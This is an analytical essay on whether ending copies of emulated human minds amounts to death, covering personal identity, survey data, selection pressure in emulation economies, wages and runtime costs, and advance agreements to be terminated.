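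Branching identity makes uploading easy to survive but termination harder to accept. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, explain that some of its supporters think each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, whose termination would be death. On that version, an operator who terminates a copy kills somebody, whether the copy has run for an hour or ten years. They contrast this with neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth's view that identity lies mainly in memories, so it may be permissible to create and delete branches as long as the memories persist. Deleting the hour-old copy would destroy almost no unique memories, but deleting the ten-year copy would destroy a great many, so even someone who cares only about memories has a reason to object, or at least to demand an archive copy first.

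The usual objection to branching identity is that if the original and the copy are both Ruth, then the original should be the copy, yet one can be dead while the other is alive. Supporters can reply that "is the same person as" connects earlier stages of a life with later ones, not two branches with each other. That seems coherent, but it isn't obvious what it adds to Parfit, who already says that Ruth has two successors and that each gives her what matters. The views differ mostly in what the copy should feel at the end, since a follower of Parfit can tell her that she is losing an hour's worth of connections, while a supporter of branching identity has to tell her that she is about to die.

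### Forgetting a party

Hanson compares ending a spur, a copy made for a short task, to forgetting a party. Someone who drinks too much may not recall hours of conversation the next day, but she doesn't usually mourn the person who had them. Hanson thinks a spur would likewise ask "Do I want to remember this?" and not "Should I die?" If the spur has spent three dull hours on a tax return and handed it over, there may be little worth remembering.

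Unlike the copy, a person who forgets a party wakes up afterwards and can think, "I must have been there." When the operator ends Ruth's copy, nobody wakes up in that position. The original hasn't forgotten the hour that the copy spent on the drawing, because she spent that hour at her own desk and remembers it. The copy won't wake up the next morning, and it may not comfort her that a woman very like her will.

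Philosophers who follow Parfit are often called reductionists, because they think facts about persons reduce to facts about bodies, memories and the links between them. They would ask what "of her own" means here. Parfit had taken sleeping pills that erased his memory of the last part of the evening if he stayed awake after swallowing them. A man still awake half an hour after taking such a pill will never remember that moment. Psychologically, he is on a branch that is about to end, while the man who wakes the next day continues from the point before the gap. People take these pills without terror. If only psychological links matter, the hour-old copy is in much the same position and has no more reason for terror than they have.

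This is a good reply, and I am not aware of a decisive answer to it from the other side.

But it rests on the reductionist premise. Someone who thinks survival requires the same brain or the same process to continue will point out that the pill-taker still has both in the morning, while the copy has neither.

The comparison with forgetting also works only for short separations. Few people mind losing the memory of an evening, but most would be horrified by a pill that erased ten years of memories, including a marriage and a language they had learned. So even if ending a copy is like forgetting, ending one that has been separate for ten years is like the disastrous memory loss that some people suffer after brain injuries. The comparison is most plausible for Hanson's spurs, which last only a few hours. The theories disagree most about these short separations, but under nearly all of them losing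 a decade is a grave loss, whether or not it counts as a death.

"Do I want to remember this?" is a sensible question for Ruth at nine, when she is deciding whether to make a spur, because she can expect to be the one who goes on. The spur faces the question at the end of the task, when she knows she won't go on. She remembers agreeing and may feel bound by it, but people sometimes change their minds when the moment comes. Evidence that Ruth would happily make spurs is therefore weaker evidence that the spurs would accept being ended.

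### What philosophers and brain preservers say

Researchers can't survey emulations, but they have run several surveys of humans about similar cases. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) reports a thirty-question survey from 2009, sent to 1,972 philosophers at 99 leading departments and answered by 931. One question was about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and rebuilds them elsewhere from new matter. Of the respondents, 36.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, 31.1 per cent that the traveller dies, and 32.7 per cent gave another answer or skipped the question. Philosophers who favoured the psychological view of identity were more likely to choose survival (correlation 0.375).

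A second PhilPapers survey in 2020 invited a broader group of 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 took part. This time more of them said the teletransporter meant death (40.1 per cent) than survival (35.2 per cent). The two surveys drew on different populations and treated skipped questions differently, so this result doesn't show that philosophers had changed their minds much. Among comparable departments, survival went from 36.2 to 36.0 per cent and death from 31.1 to 34.3.

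The 2020 survey also asked about mind uploading, which it described as replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Of the roughly one thousand philosophers who answered, 54.2 per cent chose death and 27.5 per cent survival. Those who thought they would survive the teletransporter tended to think they would survive uploading too, with a correlation of 0.65, but clearly fewer thought they would survive uploading. Doubts about consciousness may explain part of the gap. Only 39.2 per cent of respondents to another question accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious, and someone who thinks software feels nothing will naturally call uploading death, whatever their theory of identity.

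People who work on preserving brains are more hopeful. In the spring of 2025, McKenzie and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 46 practitioners of biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope of reviving them, and 22 replied. They asked whether an ideal whole brain emulation would really revive the respondent, or someone the respondent knew who had signed up for preservation. Sixteen (73 per cent) at least leaned towards yes, including 13 who mostly or fully expected that it would. Five (23 per cent) at least leaned towards no, including four who mostly or fully expected that it would not, and one was unsure. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through a biostasis conference and their own contacts. They also mention an earlier survey of cryonicists in which about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

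Ruth's question differs slightly from all of these. The traveller in the teletransporter has a successor who remembers stepping in, while the copy on the building site has only a sibling who was never there. A supporter of branching identity would answer "survival" to the teletransporter and to uploading, but "death" to ending a copy. So we can't read the 27.5 per cent as the share of philosophers who would be content to end as a spur, and the true share could well be lower. Believing that one would survive also differs from wanting to. McKenzie and colleagues note that people who expect an emulation to be them have more reason to worry about who controls the computer.

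The surveys may be better evidence of who would volunteer. If scanning destroys the brain, people who regard uploading as death will mostly refuse, unless they are dying anyway or like the idea of leaving a replica behind. The first emulations would then come largely from the minority who expect to survive, and would share that opinion. One of the biostasis practitioners said that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would stay enthusiastic, while one with philosophical reservations would probably be unhappy to learn what it was running on. But volunteers might not be the people in demand. A company that wanted the best engineers, or that could obtain preserved brains without asking anyone, would end up with a different mixture of opinions.

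Opinions could also change after the scan. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, treat identity after uploading as socially constructed. If they are right, emulations who grew used to ending copies, and whose friends and laws treated ending a copy as forgetting, might come to see it that way too. Kent gives a reason to expect limits to this. Before anyone understood genetics, he suggests, people could reasonably have thought that being a child's father was no different from acting as the father and being accepted by everyone as the father. The discovery of DNA supplied a further fact that many people now care about. A future theory of consciousness might do the same for identity, for instance by giving people a reason to think that each person can have only one successor. Kent doesn't predict such a discovery, but it might badly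 shake a society of emulations that had been ending copies for years.

### Deleting the last copy

The disagreement nearly disappears if the operator deletes the original and every archive too. No body or process continues, nobody is left who could stand in Relation R to Ruth, and there is no other branch. Even if Ruth is like a novel, which survives as long as any copy does, no copy remains.

The moral question of whether deleting the last copy would be murder may depend partly on physics. Aaronson asks whether quantum mechanics limits how well an outsider could scan, copy and predict a human brain. The no-cloning theorem, for example, rules out making a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. He thinks the question is open because known physics is consistent with either answer. If brains do depend on quantum states that can't be copied, every biological human is a last copy, and killing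 one always destroys something that nobody could restore. An ordinary digital emulation can be copied, so ending one of several identical copies doesn't cause that permanent loss. Ending the last one does, which is a reason to class it with murder.

Finality can't be all that makes a deletion murder, since burning the only manuscript of a poem is also final and isn't murder. Someone must also be harmed. Those who think that each branch is a person would say that killing one does harm even when other copies remain. But finality helps explain why people who are untroubled by the ending of a spur, a copy made for a short task, might be appalled by the deletion of a whole lineage.

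The physicist Markus Müller has argued, on the contrary, that shutting down a simulation doesn't kill the observer inside it. The argument comes from the theory he sets out in Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, which starts from observers instead of from an external world. He represents everything in an observer's mind at a given moment, including unconscious memory, as a finite string of ones and zeros, *x*. The basic quantity is the chance that the observer will next be in state *y*:

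**P**(*y* | *x*)

Müller defines this chance using algorithmic probability, under which, roughly, *y* is more likely if a short computer program could produce it from *x*. He then shows that observers governed by such chances will, in the long run, find themselves in what looks like an external world with simple laws.

**P** depends only on *x*, not on what is happening in the computer room. If Ruth's state just before the shutdown is *x*, the chances of her various next states are the same whether or not the operator pulls the plug. In this theory every observer has a next state, so from Ruth's point of view something comes next even after her program stops, although the operator's computer no longer has anything to do with it.

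This would be a great comfort if true, but there are strong reasons for caution. Müller offers the theory as a proof of principle and accepts that nobody can directly test what it implies about simulated minds. He hopes that success in predicting ordinary physics would justify some trust in its stranger consequences. The reasoning also seems to apply to humans. A human's next state would also depend only on *x*, so shooting someone would not end their experience either, and Müller derives a form of "subjective immortality" from the theory. Anyone who rejects that conclusion about humans should hesitate to rely on it for emulations.

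Even an emulation who believed Müller's theory would have reasons to resist being ended. The theory doesn't guarantee that her next experience would be pleasant or include her sister. The people in the operator's world would also lose her for good, and she could no longer work on the bridge she was designing there.

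## How competition would favour people who accept being ended

Philosophers disagree about whether ending one copy among several is a death, but most emulated people might come to hold the same view anyway. If people who accept the loss of a copy earn more than people who don't, they can afford more copies of themselves, and eventually they make up most of the population. That wouldn't show that they were right. Hanson made this argument in 1994, and Shulman developed it much further in 2010.

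### Why selection would be fast

Human values are poorly suited to producing as many descendants as possible, and Hanson thinks this is because our circumstances have changed too quickly. The Hutterites, a religious group in North America, averaged nine children per family for a century. If their descendants kept this up long enough, they would outnumber everybody else. But human generations take decades, and children don't reliably inherit their parents' values.

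Neither obstacle applies to copying. A copy is a trained adult from the moment she starts running, so the population can grow as fast as factories build hardware. She also starts with exactly the values of the person she was copied from. Hanson concludes that natural selection on values would again keep pace with changes in the world.

Once copies of the few people willing to work for very little had filled most of the jobs, further selection would depend on people's values changing with age or hardship. Hanson thinks somebody might try to speed up such changes with drugs or torture, restarting the victim from the same saved state after each failure. He doesn't recommend this, and suspects that ordinary people vary enough to make it unnecessary.

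In the long run, selection favours whoever gets the best return on their wealth, because wealth buys copies. Attitudes to death matter because some good investments will probably kill the copy who makes them. Suppose, with invented figures, that creating a copy and setting her up in business costs 10. She has a one in ten chance of earning 200, and otherwise she goes broke and is evicted from her hardware. A lineage that makes a hundred such copies spends 1,000 and can expect to get 2,000 back, but about ninety of the copies will be evicted. People who see each eviction as a death may well decline the investment, and their wealth will then grow more slowly.

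### Valuing life while shrugging off the loss of a copy

Hanson predicts that most emulations would value even a hard or short life, and that they would think little of losing a recent copy. These predictions are compatible because they concern different decisions. Someone can judge that a copy's life at a miserable wage is better than none, but that doesn't determine how they feel about that life ending while other copies carry on.

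Both predictions can be true of someone who cares a lot about her lineage but little about any particular member. Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, expects strong selection against people who refuse to make short-lived copies. He thinks that if competition were fierce enough and human nature flexible enough, emulations would want at least one of their copies to survive but wouldn't much mind losing the others. He compares this to caring more about the survival of a species than about individual animals. He is cautious about the prediction because he expects more regulation than Hanson does. He says such arguments should shift probabilities by single percentage points at most, partly because he was also applying them to civilisations on other planets.

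People who agree to be copied may not accept being ended once they are the copy. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 18* pointed out that some egoists would agree to be copied with no assurances about what happened to the copy, because they wouldn't identify with it. But the copy would be an egoist too, and would identify with herself. An employer who hired people for their willingness to be copied on these terms could end up with many workers who strongly object to being terminated. So competition favours acceptance only if it rewards how copies behave when the job is over, as well as who agrees at the start.

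### What a business could do with willing copies

Shulman describes what a business could do if its workers didn't object to deletion. Suppose an operator regularly saves the state of a worker, Ruth, and finds out when she works best, perhaps at half past nine in the morning after a good night's sleep. When a drawing needs checking, he starts a copy from the state saved at that time. He deletes the copy once she has checked the drawing, before she can get tired or bored, and starts a fresh one on the same computer for the next drawing.

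If a job needs background knowledge, one copy of Ruth first reads the railway's specifications. The operator then saves her again, so later copies already know them. Shulman thinks the procedure might multiply productivity severalfold on any task that takes less than about an hour, but it would require deleting enormous numbers of people.

The operator could also experiment by teaching a million copies of Ruth in different ways, testing them, using the best as the template for the next generation and deleting the rest. He could alter the software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, so the operator would need to be able to delete the failures and reuse their hardware. Shulman thinks the gains from these experiments could matter more than those from keeping workers fresh, because they accumulate.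 Some discoveries would work only on the mind they came from, so a rival lineage couldn't borrow them.

Deletion also helps to keep workers loyal. The operator can test the saved Ruth exhaustively, stage temptations for her and inspect her software, so every copy starts with loyalties he has checked. He then replaces each copy before experience can change its loyalties. A government could staff an army or a police force this way without the soldiers' or officers' opinions drifting. A lineage with such stable aims could also limit its own numbers to keep its wages up, without needing patent law to stop unauthorised copying.

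Shulman thinks some people alive today have attitudes that would let them accept being ended. Some agree with Parfit that psychological connections matter more than identity. Others would regard deletion as death but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. Even someone who cares only about her own future selves has a reason, before she is copied, to cultivate a concern for her fellow copies that she doesn't yet feel. Suppose Ruth cares equally about the two people she will become. She will usually get more of what she wants if each of them cares about the other as much as about herself.

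### How much ending copies would save

Hanson's later estimate, in *The Age of Em*, is more modest. He estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three but give up the chance to learn from what they do. He still expects them to do most of the work, much of it in tasks that last about a subjective hour.

We can roughly reproduce his figure by counting hours of rest. A worker who sells eight hours of each subjective day has to pay to run for all twenty-four, because she needs sleep and wants free time in the evening. A fresh copy who works for eight hours and then stops pays only for those eight, so she costs a third as much. If emulations work twelve hours a day, as Hanson thinks they might, the copy costs half as much. Shulman's "severalfold" also includes the difference between a worker at her best and the same worker on average. On this reckoning the two estimates are compatible,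 but neither is based on measurements of emulations, and the importance of alertness presumably varies a lot between jobs.

Most of the saving comes from not running the spur at full speed once her work is done, so an operator could keep nearly all of it by slowing her down drastically instead of ending her.

### Two lineages competing for the same machines

Such a saving could push people who refuse termination out of the market. In an invented example, lineage A accepts termination and produces 2 units of output per machine per period, while lineage B refuses and produces 1. Both rent machines from the same owners and pay in units of output. While the rent is below 2, A profits on each machine and wants more of them, so it bids the rent up until it reaches 2 and A breaks even. B now earns 1 and pays 2, so it loses 1 per machine per period. If B has savings of 20 units per machine, equal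 to ten periods' rent at that price, they last twenty periods.

More generally, let *g* be A's output divided by B's, and let *k* be B's savings measured in periods of rent. B's output is 1, the rent is *g*, and the savings are *k* × *g*, so B can hold out for

*k* × *g* / (*g* − 1)

periods. With *k* = 10, an advantage of 3 leaves B fifteen periods, and an advantage of 2 leaves it twenty. An advantage of only 10 per cent leaves it 110. So a small advantage delays B's exit but doesn't prevent it, if nothing else changes.

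B could do better than this in several ways. There might be too few people like A to fill all the machines, so owners would have to accept what B can pay. A may have an advantage only in short jobs, and B may do as well or better in jobs that take months to learn. B's members might also live on interest if their savings are large enough.

Members of B who dread termination might also start making spurs when their money runs low, and could then pay their rent as well as anyone else. Competition would have changed their behaviour but not their feelings. A society in which people routinely end copies could therefore still contain many who hate it, so the practice would not by itself disprove the prediction that emulated people would want to keep running.

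Selection on feelings could be weaker still if ending someone is easy. An operator who can stop a program instantly has little reason to prefer workers who don't object. Dread costs him money only if it affects the work, for instance if a spur spends her last hour trying to smuggle out a copy of herself. Owners who do the choosing, as Caplan expects humans to do at first, would therefore look for people who don't cause trouble. Some of those people will be indifferent to termination, but others will just be obedient or easily frightened.

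### Hanson's reply to Shulman

Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He doubts that emulations need to share values to get most of these gains, because property rights, contracts and trade would be enough. Farmers have long faced starvation if they couldn't grow enough, and often lost out to others who used resources more efficiently, without having to be devoted to the winners. Similarly, an emulation could accept a limited life before anyone created her. Hanson allows that competition would select to some extent for people who accept such deals peacefully, but thinks this would fall far short of producing devotion to a superorganism. Lineages would need property rights in any case to protect themselves from theft and enslavement by outsiders, and applying the same rules among their own copies would take little extra effort.

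He also thinks shared values take a lot of resources to maintain. Values match closely within one brain, fairly well within a team or firm, and much less within a nation. As the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may diverge, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of effort. Evolution has already shaped humans to work in loyal teams, so pushing us further in that direction would probably make us worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly.

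His other objection is that a business running only brief copies of one central mind will innovate less. Suppose one Ruth has spent a year on railways and another a year on harbours. It may be impossible to merge what they have learned into a single person, and the Ruth who is best on average may be worse at each job than the specialist in that job.

I think this objection works against a business with only one template, but Shulman's method allows several. The operator could keep a railway Ruth and a harbour Ruth, let each learn for as long as it is useful, and make short-lived copies of both. Hanson expects employers to train one copy and then make many copies of it. They would want trainees to vary a lot, so that a few turn out exceptionally well, but workers to vary little. This is close to Shulman's proposal for mass experiments. In a postscript to his reply, Hanson also accepts that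 copies of the same intensely trained worker would find it easier to share values and so could coordinate a bit better.

Shulman's case for short-lived copies holds up fairly well against the reply, and Hanson's own forecast relies on such copies. Shulman's case for superorganisms that dominate a whole civilisation looks much weaker. The remaining disagreement is about what a typical spur would feel. A member of a superorganism is glad to make way for the next copy, while a spur under contract might be glad too or might have come to regret her promise. Hanson bases his prediction that she won't see the end as death on his views about selection and about how flexibly people think of themselves, and the contract adds little support for it.

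### Open markets, cheap copies and stable values

Shulman's claim that superorganisms would price out self-concerned emulations assumes nearly perfect competition. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, which might leave some margin above those costs. In the example above, if machines were plentiful enough to rent for 1, lineage B would cover its costs indefinitely. Lineage A would make a profit of 1 per machine and could spend it on more copies.

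Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) distinguishes two ways a group can be outcompeted. It may lose its resources and die out, or it may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its share of population and wealth keeps falling. The second could happen to B even if property were secure and hardware plentiful. Most emulations could then be willing to accept termination even though nobody who refused had lost anything. However, Bostrom doubts that a shrinking minority could protect its property forever.

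Copying has to be quick as well as cheap. If loading a person's state into memory took an hour, there would be little point in starting a new copy for each hour's work.

The premise that copies inherit values looks more secure. Bostrom notes that people making a copy could check repeatedly that it matched the original before running it. Its values would drift later, as it learned and grew, and he doubts that anyone could predict all of that drift. Hanson mentions that identical twins who live together differ more than those raised apart, and expects members of a million-copy family to try even harder to be different. But an operator can return to an earlier file when a copy becomes rebellious. Drift is more dangerous for a lineage that refuses termination. If one of its members changes her mind and begins making profitable short-lived copies, her descendants may soon outnumber the rest.

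### Rules that one country could not keep alone

A government could forbid all this, or tax short-lived copies until they were no longer profitable. Bostrom considers a similar policy for a different problem. He worries that competition would eliminate conscious minds, or humour, love, play and the other activities that make life worthwhile, because people who gave them up would produce more. He argues that evolution doesn't make this inevitable, since laws and institutions partly determine who succeeds. He thinks taxes and subsidies would usually work better than bans, because they let the harmful practice continue only where it is most productive.

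A single country can control only what happens inside it. If its rules make it less productive, selection starts again between countries, and those with fewer scruples pull ahead. Some governments might abandon their rules as soon as they saw this coming. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution in the long run. He uses the term for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, such as a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code with some means of enforcement.

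How soon this pressure would matter depends on how fast economies grow. Shulman suggests that an emulation economy might double in a matter of weeks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two countries start with equal economies. One forbids disposable copies and its economy doubles every four weeks, while the other allows them and its economy doubles every three. After a year the second economy is about twenty times as large as the first. If the economies grew by a few per cent a year, as those of rich countries do today, the same proportional difference in growth rates would take centuries to produce that gap.

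Shulman adds that a country of superorganisms might attack first even if retaliation would destroy 90 per cent of its inhabitants, because it could replace them after rebuilding. It would still lose the hardware, and Hanson thinks emulations would fear war for that reason even if they didn't fear death.

Enforcement is difficult even with a world authority. Hanson thinks that regulating copying globally would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. Shulman would staff the inspectorate with copies of officials whose loyalties everyone has checked, and reset them to a saved state after each short period of work. These inspectors would themselves be disposable people, so a ban on disposable people could hardly use this method unless it exempted them. A world authority would otherwise need another way to keep its police honest, and Bostrom warns that a singleton could itself become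 oppressive and permanent. He claims only that we have no strong reason to assume the bad outcome isn't the default.

I find the argument persuasive when the forbidden practice gives a large and lasting advantage, but it is less clear that ending copies does. If slowing spurs down saves nearly as much as deleting them, a country could require it without losing much, and its rivals would gain little by refusing to. A ban on mass experiments that involve deletion would probably be harder to sustain, because the gains from those experiments build on one another.

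### Software that does the work for less

Everything so far assumes that employers want emulated workers. In 1994, Hanson explicitly made his argument conditional on artificial intelligence being hard to develop. In *The Age of Em*, he still expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human-level abilities when emulations arrived, which would leave a long period of high demand for emulated labour.

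By 2026 this had become the least plausible of the premises. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo from that year, says AI of roughly human generality will probably arrive within five to ten years. It quotes Max Schons, a researcher behind the 2025 survey of the emulation field, who guessed that the first human brain model would arrive by the late 2040s if earlier steps succeed, and said it could take another twenty to fifty years. According to the memo, even this model would probably be of a generic brain that couldn't learn, not of a particular person.

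The memo also estimates that an early emulation would cost $40,000 an hour to run. It would need the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $2 per chip per hour, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. It could run at up to about five times human speed. A senior professional's time costs around $200 an hour, so an emulation at top speed would do about $1,000 worth of work an hour. The same chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 instances of a leading AI model, which can already write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents. These figures are rough, and many were worked out with the help of an AI model, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

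AI would bid up the rent until neither lineage could pay it. Making spurs might double or triple lineage A's income, but that wouldn't help much if its costs were forty times its income. Selection for people who accept termination would then mostly stop, because who got copied would no longer depend on earnings.

Emulations could become much cheaper. The memo cites an estimate that the brain's cognitive work might need about a thousand times less computation than a detailed biological simulation. An emulation compressed that far, with a matching reduction in memory, would cost about $40 an hour and could undercut human professionals. But according to the memo, compressing a person that much would probably lose how their thoughts and memories develop over months or years. The memo also predicts that purpose-built AI will stay cheaper, since much of what a brain computes has nothing to do with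 abstract thought.

People in such a world would run emulations because they wanted a particular human, or a human of some kind, and their reasons would determine which attitudes to termination became common. A family paying to keep a grandmother running would have no use for a thousand copies of her that each lasted an hour, but a laboratory studying human judgement might want that many short-lived copies of one person.

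## Paying for runtime by working

An emulated person with no savings and nobody to support her has to earn the money that keeps her running. Hanson expects most emulations to earn barely enough, because copying would push wages down towards the cost of hardware. He assumes that employers will still want emulated labour, but cheap AI may mean they don't.

### Why wages would fall

When the contract lawyer in Hanson's example considers an offer to be copied, she expects to keep her own job, spouse and paintings, while the copy would start with nothing. If legal work pays well, the copy can borrow the price of her hardware, repay the loan out of her fees, and still have a life that the original thinks worth living.

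Suppose a lawyer costs $100 a day to run and earns $400 (both figures are made up). A new copy of her would earn $300 a day more than she costs, and somebody will make the copy because she, the original and the lender can all share the gain. But clients have a limited amount of work worth $400 a day to them, so as copies are added, lawyers take on less valuable work and fees fall. At $200 a day, another copy still earns twice what she costs. Copying remains profitable until fees fall to $100, or stops sooner if no capable lawyer will work for that little. Hanson points out that a handful of lawyers who reason this way would be enough to bring fees down that far. Many of the earlier lawyers would lose their work even as the total number of lawyers rose, and a large share of those still practising would be copies of one woman.

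If factories can't build computers fast enough, rents rise as well. Shulman describes people making copies until the price of computing rises to meet the falling wage. The copy just breaks even either way, while the gains go to clients as cheap legal advice or to the owners of the machines as higher rent.

Scarce skills would stop earning higher wages, because a skilled emulation could be copied as many times as employers wanted. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson predicts that firms would hire more lawyers relative to janitors, since lawyers would no longer cost more. He assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that they haven't organised to avoid competing with one another.

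Wages would stay somewhat above the cost of hardware. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson lists what a wage has to cover, which comes to

wage = *h* + *T*/*n* + *m*

Here *h* is the cost of running the worker, *T* is the cost of training someone for the job, *n* is the number of trained copies who share that cost, and *m* is the extra amount needed to get a second productive emulation to compete. Suppose training costs $1 million and each copy then works for 1,000 days. With 10,000 copies, training adds ten cents a day to the wage. With ten copies, it adds $100 a day, which doubles the wage if hardware also costs $100 a day. The extra money repays whoever paid for the training, so the worker may be no better off.

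Hanson expects almost all wages to come within a factor of four of running costs once people have scanned a thousand humans who compete for jobs and found a thousand useful ways to adjust an emulated mind. A pool that large would presumably include at least two strong candidates for nearly every job.

A factor of four allows a wide range of wages. A reviewer of the book, writing on the blog Bayesian Investor, asks whether wages would be 1 per cent or 50 per cent above subsistence, and thinks Hanson hints at the larger figure. Someone who earns 1 per cent more than it costs to run her has to work a hundred days to afford one day off, while someone who earns 50 per cent more has to work two. Part of the gap between wages and hardware costs may also pay for rest, since someone who works twelve hours a day has to earn twice the hourly cost of her hardware for each hour she works. Employers would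 have no reason to cut spending on her further if the cut made her too unproductive to cover even the lower costs.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about artificial workers in general. If their number grows faster than the supply of machines and other scarce inputs, each additional worker produces less, and wages could fall until they barely cover the cost of sustaining the workers. Epoch AI thinks humans probably couldn't live on such wages. The wages could also be too low to cover an emulation's running costs if cheaper AI systems can do the same work.

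### When a worker can't pay her bill

An emulation without savings can keep running as long as

*w* + *y* ≥ *c* × *s*

where *w* is her wage and *y* her other income, both per unit of objective time. The right-hand side is her running cost, *c*, multiplied by her speed, *s*. Ruth's railway copy costs $100 a day at speed 1. If the railway pays her $90 a day and a small investment brings in $5, she is $5 short.

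She could run more slowly. At half speed she would earn $45, still collect $5 from her investment, and pay $50 for runtime, so she would break even. Without the investment, slowing down would shrink her shortfall but never close it, because her wage falls in proportion to her costs. She would also need an employer who would accept a slower engineer. Hanson suggests that a slow mind could steer a supertanker, but colleagues in a design office would probably find one frustrating to work with.

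Moving to cheaper hardware is easier for Ruth than for a faster emulation. In his Singularity Summit talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) explains that fast emulations need to be close together to meet in virtual reality, because signals take time to travel. At human speed, Ruth could attend a meeting from anywhere on Earth without a noticeable delay, while someone running 256 times faster would have to be within about sixty kilometres of the others. So Ruth's program can move to wherever electricity and space are cheapest. But her competitors can do the same, and once they have, her wage will probably fall to reflect their lower costs.

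Retraining is riskier. She pays $100 a day and earns nothing while she learns harbour design, and then she has to compete with lineages that trained one harbour engineer and made ten thousand copies. She is more likely to succeed in a trade too small to justify training and copying a specialist, or in one where her year on the railway gives her an advantage.

A loan helps if the problem is temporary. If a better contract starts in sixty days, Ruth needs to borrow only $300. If no better contract is coming, borrowing makes the shortfall larger, since she'll owe repayments as well as rent. She might instead sell a tenth of her future wages, which would bring in cash now but leave her with $81 a day from the railway. That makes sense if she spends the cash on something that raises her wage by more than she gave up. Hanson's 1994 essay recommends that humans exchange part of their future wages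 for shares in mutual funds before uploads drive those wages down. An emulation could do this too, but only while investors still expected her to earn well.

### Growing too inflexible to compete

Even a worker who always pays her bills may eventually lose her job. Hanson argues that brains, like other complex systems that adapt to their surroundings, become less flexible as they gain experience of particular environments. He expects emulations to be unable to compete with younger ones after a few subjective centuries. At 1,000 times human speed, two hundred subjective years take seventy-three days of ordinary time. He told io9 that a typical office worker might run at about that speed so that her whole career would fit into the time the economy takes to double. Someone running more slowly would see her job change before she was ready to retire.

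The evidence that emulated minds would lose flexibility with long experience is indirect, because no human has lived for two hundred years. Old people often find it hard to learn new skills, but their brain cells have aged too, and an emulation's operator could leave cellular ageing out of the model. Hanson relies on a comparison with other complex systems, such as software that becomes harder to modify the longer people use it. The comparison makes some loss of flexibility plausible but gives little indication of whether it would take two centuries or two thousand years.

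However, when wages barely cover costs, even a small loss might be enough to put an older worker out of a job, because she would be competing with her younger self. If Ruth at two hundred learns new methods 10 per cent more slowly than she did at fifty, an employer can restart her from an archive copy saved at fifty and train that copy instead. Her lineage might then keep working indefinitely, although every copy in it would eventually become unemployable. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, explains that such a copy could be erased, retire at a slow speed, or go into storage and wake up occasionally to see what had changed. To avoid erasure, she would need savings from her working life or somebody else's money.

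### Copies made on credit

Hanson expects loans to pay for many of the new copies. The original or an outsider might lend the money, perhaps as a joint investment in which the lender shares the risk. In the 2012 talk, Hanson leaves open whether a new copy would receive a gift or a loan, and says most of his predictions would be the same either way. The difference matters a great deal to the copy, because if she starts in debt she has to earn more than her running costs from the beginning.

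Suppose a lender pays $10,000 each to start five copies of Ruth, and one goes broke without repaying anything. Leaving interest aside, the other four must repay $12,500 each for the lender to recover the $50,000. A lender who expects one failure in five will therefore charge every borrower an extra $2,500. Hanson suggests that lenders might refuse to deal with anyone whose fellow copy had deliberately defaulted, or might lend to the lineage as a whole. If the lineage guarantees the loans, the other four copies must still each pay an extra $2,500 to cover the missing $10,000.

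A guarantee changes who has a reason to prevent failure, though it doesn't make failure any cheaper on average. The lineage will think harder before making copies for doubtful jobs. It may pay a struggling member's rent for a month if that would get her back to work. It may also want to end her before she runs up more debts that the others have to repay.

Hanson writes that a copy who runs out of money may have to be "evicted" from her brain and body. The owner stops her program and rents the hardware to someone else, so unlike an evicted human tenant, she stops thinking. If he saves her state and sends it to her lineage, she is paused, and they can restart her when they have the money. If he wipes the machine without saving it, he terminates her. Storing her would presumably cost far less than running her, so he would save little by deleting her.

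A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that an emulation is a slave if the owner of her hardware deletes her for not working. The reader thinks her position differs from that of a lazy man who starves, because another person kills her. The objection is most convincing when the owner destroys the file that stores her state, since he could have taken back his machine without doing so. An owner who hands over the file has behaved more like an ordinary landlord.

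In another discussion on Overcoming Bias, one reader argued that subsistence work is voluntary as long as the worker can refuse it without suffering, even if refusing means death. Another replied that the worker has no real choice if she is very unlikely to find anything else. Either way, a worker who wants to keep running will accept almost any job that pays for her runtime, which helps push wages down.

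### Agreeing in advance to end

In his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson described a kind of advance agreement under which a copy starts with certain resources and its life ends when it can no longer pay.

For example, Ruth agrees to let an operator copy her, give the copy $3,000, and terminate the copy when the money is gone. Running the copy costs $100 a day, so she has thirty days to find work. She finds none, and on the thirtieth day she says she would like to go on living.

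The operator can reply that the copy agreed to this. She even remembers agreeing, whereas nobody remembers consenting to be born. But when Ruth signed, she had two futures ahead of her. In one, she would keep her home and her job and share in whatever the copy earned. The copy got the other future and has to keep the promise alone, though she didn't exist as a separate person when Ruth made it. If each copy is a new individual, somebody else signed away her life. If she and Ruth are the same person, she made the promise herself, but she may have misjudged how she would feel on the last day.

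Human contract law usually holds people to promises they regret. *Binding Future Selves* (2014), a law review article, notes that courts have made exceptions on some matters of great personal significance. Even if courts should not enforce a promise to end, emulated people might keep making such promises, and lineages whose copies reliably kept them would have an advantage in the market.

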